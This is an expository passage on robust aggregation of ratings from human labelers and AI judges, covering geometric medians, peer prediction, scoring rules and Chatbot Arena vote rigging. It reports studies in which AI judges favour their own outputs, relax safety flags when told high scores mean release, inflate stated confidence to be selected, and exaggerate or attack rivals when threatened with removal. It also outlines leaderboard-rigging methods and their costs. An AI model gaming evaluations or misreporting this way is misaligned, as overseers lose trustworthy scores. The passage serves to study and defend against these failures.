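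Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old language model, to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. They used a dataset of about 500,000 WiFi transmissions and ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. Their method had a higher win rate than the median, Hedge and three other methods. They count a win when the fine-tuned model is right and the original GPT-2 is wrong, so the win rate doesn't account for questions that the model got wrong only after fine-tuning. Because the reports came from radio measurements of a physical fact, the experiment tested how well the methods combine evidence rather than how well they reconcile people's preferences.

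The method tolerates some errors in that evidence. If the recorded truth is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their belief by at most $\varepsilon$, and the upper bound on regret per round rises by $2\varepsilon$.

### Weight is not the same as getting one's way

The proof of honesty assumes that workers maximize their expected raw weight, which fits a platform that pays them in proportion to it. But a worker's influence depends on their share of the total weight. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted workers report 1 on a single question, and the last thinks both answers are equally likely. With $\eta = 0.2$, roughly what the formula gives for 100 rounds, this worker maximizes their expected share after the round by reporting about 0.45 instead of 0.5. This is because the others lose weight if they are wrong, so each unit of weight the worker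 keeps is then a larger share of the total. The distortion shrinks with more rounds because $\eta$ gets smaller.

A labeler who wants a particular result has a stronger reason to lie. In the last round, lying can't reduce the labeler's later influence because there are no more rounds. If one of two equally weighted labelers believes 0.7 and the other reports 0.3, the first can raise the mean from 0.5 to 0.65 by reporting 1. In earlier rounds, the labeler must balance influence now against influence later, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

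### When there is no truth to score against

Accuracy weights suit labelers who supply evidence, one of the three roles Coyne describes. For labelers who represent the public, the method can penalize honest disagreement. Suppose 80% of customers prefer answers without the Pell Grant, and one labeler always reports 1 for mentioning it because they want it mentioned. That labeler's average squared error is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a labeler who always reports 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the second labeler has more than 23 times the first one's weight after 50 rounds. The first labeler could keep more weight by predicting what customers want, but then nobody would report what low-income students want.

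Judging reports against the majority's answer instead of the truth strengthens the incentive to misreport. Hao and Duan show that, under a common method that estimates each worker's reliability from agreement with the others, a worker gains by reporting the answer they expect from the majority.

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) look for careless users without checking individual answers. They show each user pairs of replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people choose the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, a user who does so 60% of the time counts as half attentive, and one who does so 50% of the time appears to be guessing. The 70% figure has to be estimated separately, for example from a few dozen expert judgments. The method assumes that attentive users have the same overall preference, so it would also classify someone who sincerely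 prefers the weaker model's style as careless.

Peer prediction rewards honest reports when nobody can check them against a known truth. Hao and Duan cite papers on it by Drazen Prelec (2004) and by Nolan Miller and colleagues (2005). It treats each report as a forecast of what another participant will report, and scores that forecast. In an example from *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), participants are of type H or L. An H believes that a peer is H with probability 2/3, while an L is certain that a peer is H. An H expects a score of 5/9 for reporting honestly and 1/3 for reporting L. An L expects 1 for reporting honestly and 7/9 for reporting H. Unlike a majority score, this score rewards the rarer report when it is sincere. Researchers have since tried such scores on language models.

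These payments have several weaknesses. In the same example, two participants who agree always to report H get 7/9 each, more than the 2/3 they average by being honest. If one always reports H and the other always L, neither can gain by changing, although their reports contain no information. The designer must also know what each type believes. If an L actually thinks that only 60% of peers are H, reporting H earns 0.51 and reporting honestly earns only 0.20. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), which studies rewards for truthful reports over repeated rounds, notes that the standard theory usually assumes the designer knows how types are distributed. Even with correct beliefs, the reward for honesty must exceed whatever a labeler could gain by shifting the policy in their favor.

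## Combining scores from AI judges

Payments and accuracy weights are meant for participants who respond to incentives. When language models do the scoring, error is a more common problem than deliberate misreporting. A judge model may return unreadable text, give everything top marks or favor its own writing. The geometric median can limit the effect of one faulty judge, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share. There is much less evidence on how well it works when models choose their scores to get a particular result.

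### From one judge to a jury

An evaluator gives a judge model the output to be scored and a rubric listing the attributes and the range of scores. The model replies in text, and a program called a parser extracts the scores. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed averaging the scores of a panel of small, varied models instead of using one large model. In their experiments, the panel did as well as or better than a single large judge.

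Averaging works best when the judges' errors are independent and have a mean of zero. The average of $N$ equally accurate judges then has $1/N$ the expected squared error of a single judge. RoPoLL (Robust Panel of LLM Judges) replaces the mean with the geometric median of the judges' score vectors.

### A model of failing judges

Acharya and colleagues describe failures with a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. If $y^*$ is the output's true score vector, judge $i$ reports

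$$\hat y_i = \begin{cases} y^* + \varepsilon_i & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha_i \\ \eta_i & \text{with probability } \alpha_i \end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is an ordinary error that averages zero, and $\eta_i$ can be anything at all. The model covers several typical failures:

- **All zeros.** The parser finds no usable scores, for example because the judge refuses to answer.
- **Maximum scores.** A flattering judge rates every output near the top of the scale.
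- **Mixed extremes.** A judge confuses the attributes and gives some the lowest score and others the highest.
- **Out-of-scale values.** The parser reads a number that is not a possible score.

Adding judges doesn't remove the bias that such failures cause in the mean. If every judge returns zero 10% of the time for an output that deserves a 4, the mean averages 3.6, whether there are three judges or 300. Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean's bias has no upper limit, but unlimited bias requires scores outside the scale. If the parser rejected those scores, a 10% failure rate could bias the mean by at most a tenth of the scale on each attribute.

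### What the error bound guarantees

For the geometric median $g$ of $N$ independent judges, Acharya and colleagues prove that

$$\|g - y^*\| \le C_{\alpha+\beta}\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \sigma\left(C_1\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{c}\log\tfrac{2(1-\alpha)}{\beta}}\right)$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-N\beta^2/2}$. The symbols mean:

- $\alpha$ is the judges' average failure rate, which must be below one half.
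- $\beta$ is a safety margin that the analyst chooses, smaller than $\tfrac12 - \alpha$.
- $\sigma$ is the size of ordinary errors, and $d$ is the number of attributes.
- $C_{\alpha+\beta}$ is Minsker's constant for a share $\alpha+\beta$ of arbitrary reports.
- $C_1$ and $c$ are fixed constants that the theorem does not specify.

Most judges' reports are probably within a distance $\rho$ of the truth. When they are, the geometric median is within a small multiple of $\rho$ of the truth, whatever the other judges report.

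The bound guarantees little for small juries. With three judges and a failure rate of 10%, $\beta$ must be below 0.4, so the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of only about 21% at best. Raising this to 95% with $\beta = 0.3$ would take 67 judges. Adding judges raises the probability but doesn't tighten the bound, because $\rho$ doesn't depend on $N$.

Acharya and colleagues also prove a limit on what any rule can achieve. In the worst case, the expected error is at least a constant times

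$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{d/N} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

The paper says that, as the jury grows, its two bounds shrink at the same rate. That doesn't follow from the theorem as stated, because the theorem's upper bound doesn't shrink as the jury grows.

### A report that looks normal on each attribute

Acharya and colleagues use an example to explain why they prefer the geometric median to the coordinate-wise median. An output deserves (2.5, 2.5) on two attributes scored from 0 to 5, but a faulty judge reports (0, 5). Each score is possible, but the report as a whole is 3.54 away from the correct scores. They argue that the coordinate-wise median detects nothing unusual on either attribute, while the geometric median gives the report less weight.

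The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median handle this faulty judge equally well. Suppose two sound judges report (2.3, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.3). With the faulty judge added, both medians are (2.3, 2.6), while the mean is (1.63, 3.3). The faulty judge gives the lowest score on the first attribute and the highest on the second, so the coordinate-wise median uses neither score.

The medians differ more when two of three judges fail. Suppose an output deserves a 2 on each of five attributes scored from 0 to 4. One judge reports all 2s, and the other two report 0 or 4 at random on each attribute. The coordinate-wise median is off by 2 wherever the two faulty judges agree, which happens on half the attributes on average. The geometric median usually lies somewhere between the reports. Its root-mean-square distance from the true scores is about 1.8, compared with 2.1 for the mean and 3.2 for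 the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median's advantage on this kind of failure therefore comes largely from its smaller errors when most of the judges are faulty.

### Injected errors on three benchmarks

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human scores for 1,000 outputs on five attributes. UltraFeedback has scores for 1,000 outputs on four attributes, but they came from GPT-4, so "truth" there means agreement with another model. HelpSteer 3 has a single number for each comparison of two answers, so it can't be used to compare the two kinds of median, which are the same in one dimension.

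They formed four juries of three models each, with each jury totaling between 21 and 89 billion parameters. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the individual scores with false ones. The table compares the geometric median with the mean for the largest jury.

| Injected scores | Error of the geometric median |
|---|---|
| All zeros | Within 0.3 of the mean's error |
| Reversed, so that high scores become low | Within 0.3 of the mean's error |
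| Lowest or highest score at random on each attribute | Lower at every rate |
| Random values far outside the scale | Lower by a factor of ten to several hundred |

The main result is for random extremes at a rate of 30% on HelpSteer 2. A jury with 38 billion parameters had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean, a reduction of about 19% without extra model calls. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. That comparison favors the jury, because a single judge has no other scores to offset a false one. The jury's reduction of about 0.27 is also no larger than the differences of up to 0.3 that Acharya and colleagues call small for zeros and reversed scores.

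The largest errors are the least informative about real evaluations. With out-of-scale values at a rate of 40%, the mean's error on HelpSteer 2 reached 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2. Both results were useless, because no two valid score vectors on that benchmark are more than 8.9 apart. A parser that discarded impossible scores would have prevented both errors.

The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median on every kind of corruption except random extremes. Without injected errors, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4%.

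In a further test, Acharya and colleagues replaced some of the models' scores with the true score plus random noise. The mean did slightly better than the medians, as theory predicts when errors center on the truth. But all three rules became more accurate as the noisy scores replaced more of the models' scores, so the models' ordinary errors must have been worse than the noise.

The false scores in these tests follow a fixed procedure. No model chooses its score based on the aggregation rule or the other judges' reports to influence the result. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on failures that occur naturally.

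### Why three judges count as one and a half

A jury's accuracy depends on how independent its members are. If all judges have errors of the same size and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\gamma$, the mean of $N$ judges is only as accurate as the mean of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\gamma}$$

independent judges. The number of effective judges can never exceed $1/\gamma$, however large the jury.

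The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. At these correlations, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges on HelpSteer and 1.2 on UltraFeedback, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.0 and 1.4. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the error fell sharply between one and three judges and hardly changed with a fourth.

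However, judges' scores can be correlated even when their errors are not. Perfect judges would have perfectly correlated scores, because they would all rate good outputs highly and bad ones poorly. Acharya and colleagues also measured something closer to the error correlation used in the formula: whether two judges tend to be near the reference score on the same outputs. That correlation was 0.45 to 0.53, which again makes three judges worth about one and a half independent ones. This estimate may still be too high, since a mistaken reference label makes all the judges look wrong at once.

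Correlated errors also make a median more likely to fail. The median of three judges' scores can tolerate only one bad score. If each judge fails on 10% of outputs independently, two or more fail on 2.8% of them. Suppose instead that on half of all outputs the judges either all fail or all succeed, perhaps because the prompt is in a language they handle badly, and that they fail independently on the rest. If each judge still fails 10% of the time in each half, a majority fails on 6.4% of outputs.

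The version of the error bound for correlated judges holds with probability at least $1 - 1/(\beta^2 N_{\text{eff}})$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges the jury is equivalent to. Since $\beta$ is below one half, this probability is positive only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ is more than four. With the correlations that Acharya and colleagues measured, $N_{\text{eff}}$ could not exceed about 2.2 for any jury. The guarantee is therefore empty at these correlations for a jury of any size, including the three-judge case that they acknowledge.

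Asking one model several times is an even weaker substitute for independent judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that juries made of repeated samples add little when the errors are correlated. They also found that the order and length of answers still affected stronger judges, though less than weaker ones.

### Biases that most judges share

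The contamination model assumes that a working judge is right on average. If most judges share a bias, every median of their scores will have it too. *LLM-REVal* (2025) gives an example from simulated peer review, in which all three reviewer models scored papers written by language models higher than matched papers by people. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the model-written paper, human annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the model's in 33.3%. The sample is small, and picking the most extreme pairs makes disagreement more likely, but a median of the three reviewers' scores would have kept the bias.

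Judges also favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each judge gave its own medical answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer, and every judge ranked its own more favorably. Comparing ranks for the same answer matters because a judge may prefer its own answer for being better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can mix bias with quality.

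In the medical study, hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the judges' bias. Judges who saw the names were slightly less biased, by about 8% of the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persists when judges check outputs against a rubric, and that it is strongest for outputs a judge recognizes as its own. The two findings are compatible, since a model may recognize its own style without a name attached.

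An evaluator can leave a model off the jury when that model's output is being graded. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which 12 models set tasks, answered them and graded one another, supports this. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, grades from other models tracked correct answers more closely than the models' grades for themselves. But excluding only the model that wrote the answer may not be enough. In the medical study, judges favored answers by other models from the same family about as much as their own. If two of three jurors come from the same family as the model being graded, those two biased jurors can outvote the third.

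These studies don't show that self-preference is strategic, although it resembles self-interest. A judge that overrates its own answers may be sincerely reporting its assessment, whereas a strategic judge would misreport its assessment to change the result.

### Scripted attackers

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) applied the geometric median to AI judges' scores a year before RoPoLL. In its system, DecentLLMs, several models answer a question and other models score each answer on five criteria. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's score vectors and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

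In one test, eight honest judges faced a growing number of scripted colluders, who gave one bad answer full marks and the honest answers zero. The system still chose a good answer with six colluders, but with seven it chose the bad one, although the honest judges were in the majority. Jo and Park attribute this to the rule's theoretical limit, but an honest majority guarantees only that the result stays within some distance of the honest reports. The seven colluders all pull toward one point, while the eight honest judges pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel each other out.

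A simpler rule, the ordinary median of the judges' totals, would still have chosen the best answer with seven colluders. In the scores Jo and Park print for this example, every honest judge gave the best answer a total of at least 66 and the bad answer a total of at most 39. Because eight of the 15 judges are honest, each answer's median must fall within the range of the honest judges' totals.

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary median on a network that pays models for good answers. The evaluators were five small programs that measure text similarity, not LLM judges. Before any attack, the median's correlation with accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the mean, largely because one evaluator tended to give worse answers higher scores. When 80% of evaluators were malicious and marked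 answers down, the median lost slightly more than the mean, because it falls among the majority's scores. The network also pays evaluators for agreeing with the combined score, which rewards guessing the consensus.

### What a strategic judge could gain

When the geometric median combines scores from three judges, a judge can gain little by misreporting if its only goal is to bring the combined scores close to its own target. Given the other two reports, the judge can move the result to any point from which those reports lie at least 120 degrees apart. These points form a lens between the two reports. Comparing the lens with the results of honest reports shows that the strategic gain is never more than $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.155, for any number of attributes. The unlimited gains that El-Mhamdi and colleagues found require more than three judges.

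The gain is often much smaller than that. Suppose two judges report (2, 3) and (4, 3), and the third wants (4, 5). If the third judge reports honestly, the result is about (3.58, 3.42), which is 1.63 from that judge's target. The best false report moves the result to (3.42, 3.50), which is 1.61 away, a gain of only 1.4%.

This limit doesn't apply when a judge cares about which answer wins. Suppose a jury scores two answers out of 10 on a single attribute, and the answer with the higher median wins.

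| | Two other judges | Third judge, honest | Median | Third judge, false | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 and 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer B | 7 and 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The third judge prefers A, but if that judge reports honestly, B wins. It can make A win by raising A's score to 10. The ordinary median is strategyproof for a judge whose goal is to keep each answer's median score close to its own score, but this judge's goal is for its favorite to win. Judges have the same reason to exaggerate when a jury chooses the best of several answers, and a judge that wrote one of the answers would have an obvious favorite.

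### When a stated confidence wins selection

The closest experimental evidence concerns stated confidence, not preferences. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language-model agents each proposed material in response to a web query and stated the probability that it was relevant. The system forwarded the two proposals with the highest stated confidence. The agents used three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

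For each of 200 queries, the experimenters fixed every agent's proposal, evidence and initial confidence, and asked for the confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff rewarded agents for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher on average than when the question was repeated without any incentive, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a standard scoring rule, which subtracts the squared error of the stated probability, reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

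The models' stated confidence also changed without an incentive, moving up or down by 0.185 on average when they were simply asked again. The rise of 0.218 is measured against these repeated answers, so it reflects the incentive and not this instability. However, the models didn't start from a fixed confidence score that they then inflated.

The scoring rule fails near the cutoff because a small lie costs very little there. Overstating a probability by 0.05 costs 0.0025 in expected score, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection. Two other schemes cancel that benefit:

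- **Compensated Proper Scoring** deducts the value of being selected from the agent's payoff, so only the accuracy score is left.
- **The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism** makes the same deduction and pays the same score. It also credits the agent with the value of its proposal if the system selects it and it proves relevant, and charges the agent for displacing others, as in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment.

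Suppose there is one place, which is worth 0.3 to an agent that believes its proposal has a 60% chance of being relevant. A rival reports 0.7, and a relevant proposal is worth 1 to the system. The agent's expected payoffs are:

| Payoff rule | Honest report, 0.6 | False report, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | 0 | 0.30 |
| Benefit plus accuracy score | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.76 | 0.72 |
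| Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Under both compensated schemes, the agent loses 0.04 in accuracy by lying. Under the audited one, it also loses 0.1, because the lie replaces a proposal reported at 0.7 with one that the agent expects to be worth 0.6. The larger penalty helps when agents estimate their payoffs imprecisely. With moderate noise in the estimates, 11.2% of reports changed the selection by mistake under the audited scheme, compared with 18.6% under the simpler one.

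Zhou and colleagues tested both schemes with a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, and the model chose which one to make.

| Payoff rule, with the tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit plus accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% |

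The compensated schemes nearly removed the distortion, but the models only had to pick the highest payoff from a list. Zhou and colleagues report no test of either scheme without the tool. With the ordinary scoring rule, the tool increased the distortion, raising the average distance from 0.225 to 0.325. A model better at working out its payoffs may therefore be more likely to exploit a flawed rule.

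Both schemes require an estimate of what selection is worth to the agent. When that estimate was off by 5%, the system chose the same proposals as it would have under honest reports only 46.5% of the time with the audited scheme and about 15% of the time with the simpler one. Both schemes also depend on facts that the system can check later, such as whether a document was relevant. It has no comparable way to check how much weight an answer's tone should get. Zhou and colleagues also leave out collusion and benefits that the platform doesn't control.

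### Other signs that models respond to stakes

Judge models also score responses differently when told what their scores will be used for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) showed three judge models the same responses with and without a sentence about the consequences for the model under review. When the sentence stated that high scores would lead to that model's release to millions of users, all three judges flagged fewer borderline-harmful responses from one benchmark as unsafe. The share flagged fell from 38.7% to 34.7% for one judge, from 33.1% to 23.3% for another, and from 38.7% to 31.4% for the third.

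Gupta and colleagues suspect that the judges' leniency came from a trained habit of avoiding conflict rather than from calculation, because a judge that reasoned about public safety should have become stricter. All three judges shifted in the same direction, so combining their scores with a median would not remove the leniency.

Competition also changes what models write. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four models that only one proposal could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In a persuasive-writing task, a score for behavior such as exaggerating their own contributions and attacking rivals rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Feedback from an impartial judge model lowered the behavior score to 0.71. The models in this study competed by making arguments rather than by choosing numbers for a known rule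 to combine.

*Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewer models whose ratings change over several rounds. The ratings made the final decisions more accurate, but the reviewers learned to exploit the rating system without putting more effort into their reviews.

A direct test would give a model a preference, a voting rule and the other votes, and see whether it finds a lie that gets it a better outcome. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that does this for 600 small elections under five voting rules. A program tries every possible ballot to find whether such a lie exists and which one is best. Researchers can then distinguish a model that votes honestly from one that tries to cheat and miscalculates. The paper reports baselines but no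 results for language models. It also describes an earlier study of more than 100,000 small neural networks, which learned to manipulate the Borda count more easily than instant-runoff voting.

The benchmark's rules choose among fixed alternatives and do not include the geometric or coordinate-wise median. No published experiment appears to have tested either median against AI judges that choose their scores strategically. The same method would work for both medians, because a judge that scores five attributes in whole numbers from 0 to 4 has only 3,125 possible reports, few enough for a program to find the best misreport in every case.

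## Crowd platforms with fake accounts and missing ratings

An LLM jury has a fixed list of judges, and every judge scores every output. But anyone can join an open platform, so one person can vote through many accounts (a Sybil attack). The platform also has far more items than any voter could rate, so most items get only a few ratings.

Fake accounts weaken the guarantees of the earlier rules because those guarantees depend on the number of reports rather than the number of people. In the earlier example with reports of 2, 4, 7 and 9, a fifth person who wants 10 can only get a median of 7 with one account. With three accounts that all report 10, they get 9, and with five they get 10. Each account reports the score its owner really wants, so the owner misreports only the number of people.

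### Rigging Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Hiding the names should stop voters from favoring a particular model, unless they can recognize it from its answers.

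*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple classifiers could identify a model from its responses with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. The researchers then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard, built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker misidentified models 5% of the time and voted only when the target model seemed to be present.

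| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Battles started |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 3rd to 5th | 3,756 | 237,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker starts far more battles than they vote in because the target rarely comes up. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer real votes. According to the paper's summary, a shift of one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results include exceptions, such as the 3,125 votes it took to push the third-placed model down to fourth.

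Without defenses, the attacker's main expense would be building the classifier, at about \$440. Defenses make the attack more expensive by requiring more accounts or raising the cost of each vote. If Arena allowed each account 50 battles, moving from fifth to first would take 4,120 accounts. If it ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for every battle, at about \$2.20 each, and the same move would cost roughly \$450,000.

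*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker trying to promote a target model can also use battles in which it doesn't appear. A Bradley–Terry score depends on the strength of a model's opponents, so votes that raise the score of a model the target has often beaten also raise the target's score. In a simulation with 129 models and about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 rigged votes lifted a target about ten places with this method, but only four when the attacker voted only in the target's battles. The method still gained at least five places when the target appeared in none of the new battles. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gains by only about one place on average.

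Min and colleagues report that "hundreds" of votes can improve a rank, but the ten-place gains took thousands. Unlike the other paper, theirs counts every battle as a vote, so their figure of 20,000 is comparable to those in the right-hand column of the table.

Neither team changed the real leaderboard. Both told Arena about the problem in 2024, and Arena said in the first paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings.

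The rankings are fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes could change which models ranked highest on Arena and similar platforms for images, web design and search. When two models are nearly tied, a few votes decide their order, whether those votes are careless, rigged or sincere.

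### Defenses and their side effects

When the first study appeared, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filters for leaked model names more consistently and extended the removal of duplicate votes to images and video. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos.

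Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. It also commits Arena to publish its ranking code and part of its data so outsiders can check the results. The ranking of a newly listed model with little more than 1,000 votes is still easy to manipulate, since a few hundred rigged votes would be a large share of the model's total.

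Filters can miss fake votes and remove honest ones. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model was the clear favorite on past results. Even at the filter's strictest setting, their attack still raised a model six or seven places. If one model beats another 75% of the time, a filter set at 70% also discards every sincere vote for the weaker model, which then appears never to win. Checks for unusual voters can flag honest people with uncommon tastes and miss an attacker who copies ordinary voters' choices.

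Betting markets give people a financial reason to rig votes. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* is a betting market on Arena scores at the end of 2026, with about \$95,000 traded. Castle, which sells bot detection, points out in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that traders can profit by influencing an event as well as by predicting it. An anonymous forum user claimed to have won bets by rigging votes, but the claim is unconfirmed.

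Companies can also improve a model's rank without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of 5 points, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference. Arena still allows companies to test several variants, but now marks the resulting score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

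### When one rating decides an item

Arena has many votes for each of a few hundred models, whereas a platform that rates videos or posts has few ratings for each of many items. If only one person has rated a video, the median and the mean of its ratings are both whatever that person reported. A hostile user can look for items that nobody else has rated and choose their scores freely.

Attackers who are a small minority on the platform can be the majority of raters on a single item, so a breakdown point of one half gives little protection. The geometric median doesn't help either, because the distance between two report vectors is undefined when most of their entries are missing.

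Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit each voter's effect directly. A rule has Lipschitz resilience $L$ if adding or removing one voter never changes any item's score by more than $L$:

$$|F_a(\theta) - F_a(\theta_{-n})| \le L \quad \text{for every voter } n \text{ and item } a$$

Here $F_a$ is the combined score of item $a$, and $\theta_{-n}$ is the set of reports without voter $n$. A group of 10 attackers can therefore move a score by at most $10L$, even if nobody else has rated the item. A voter who stays but changes their report can move a score by at most $2L$.

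The median violates this limit even on items with many ratings. If 50 people report −5 and 50 report 5, one more voter can move the median to either −5 or 5.

### The regularized median

Allouah and colleagues satisfy the limit with the quadratically regularized median, which adds one term to the usual sum of distances:

$$\text{QrMed}_L(\theta) = \arg\min_z \; \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

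The sum covers only the voters who rated the item. Each of them pulls the score $z$ toward their report with a force of one, as in the geometric median. The extra term pulls the score back to zero like a spring, with a force of $z/L$. An extra voter changes the total force by at most one, and the spring's force changes by one when the score moves by $L$, so the extra voter can move the score by at most $L$.

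If $L$ is 0.1, the spring pulls on a score of $z$ with a force of $10z$. A lone vote of 10 moves the score only to 0.1, where the spring's force equals the voter's maximum pull of 1. Twenty votes of 1 produce a score of exactly 1, because the spring's force there is 10 and the voters can resist up to 20. In general, a group that agrees on a score $s$ gets that score if the group has at least $|s|/L$ members.

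The next table shows what happens if attackers who report −1,000 join those 20 honest voters.

| Attackers | Ordinary median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 21 | −1,000 | −0.1 |
| 30 | −1,000 | −1 |

The ordinary median is more accurate than the regularized median while honest voters are in the majority, but useless once they aren't. The regularized median starts to lose accuracy with fewer attackers, but each attacker can shift it by at most 0.1.

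### Why one voter cannot gain on one item

Lipschitz resilience limits the damage a voter can do, but it doesn't establish that honesty is a voter's best strategy. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their full system is strategyproof. For a single item with a fixed set of voters, the answer follows from the formula and Moulin's theorem about medians with phantoms, which are fixed votes that a designer adds to the real ones.

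Suppose $N$ people rate the item, and $b$ of the reports lie below the result $z$. If no report lies exactly at $z$, then $N-b$ voters pull up and $b$ pull down, and the spring must balance the difference:

$$\frac{z}{L} = (N - b) - b, \quad \text{so} \quad z = L(N - 2b)$$

The result is therefore either one of the reports or one of the $N+1$ values $L(N-2k)$, where $k$ runs from 0 to $N$. If we place a phantom at each of these values, $b$ reports and $N-b$ phantoms lie below $z$, for a total of $N$ values. Another $N$ lie above it, so $z$ is the median of all $2N+1$ reports and phantoms.

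If $z$ does lie on a report, suppose that $b$ reports are below it and $a$ above. The reports at $z$ can hold it in place as long as

$$L(2a - N) \le z \le L(N - 2b)$$

By the right-hand inequality, at least $b+1$ phantoms are at or above $z$, so at most $N$ of the $2N+1$ values are below it. By the left-hand one, at most $N$ are above it. Again, $z$ is the median. In every case, then,

$$\text{QrMed}_L(\theta) = \text{median}\big(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N,\; LN,\; L(N-2),\; \dots,\; -LN\big)$$

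With three voters and an $L$ of 0.1, the phantoms are at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If the reports are −2, 0.2 and 5, the result is 0.1.

A voter with single-peaked preferences therefore can't gain by misreporting. Abstaining doesn't help either, since an honest vote can only move the result toward the voter's preferred score and not past it.

If all the reports are more extreme than the phantoms, the rule works much like a tally of upvotes and downvotes. The score is $L$ times the difference between the number of people who rated the item above zero and the number who rated it below.

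The derivation doesn't protect against extra accounts. Someone who wants an otherwise unrated item to score 1 can bring its score to 0.1 with one account and to 1 with ten.

### Putting voters on a common scale

People also use rating scales differently. One person's 3 may mean the same as another's 7, and people who rate only excellent items may give low scores to things they would recommend. If everyone rated everything, the platform could correct for this by stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this fails when ratings are missing.

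In an example from Allouah and colleagues, everyone agrees that four items deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters rate only the first three items, as −3, −2 and 0 on their own scale. The rest rate only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6 on theirs. Rescaling each person's scores separately to run from 0 to 1 gives the first group 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group 0, 2/3 and 1. The groups now appear to disagree about the second and third items, although they have the same opinions.

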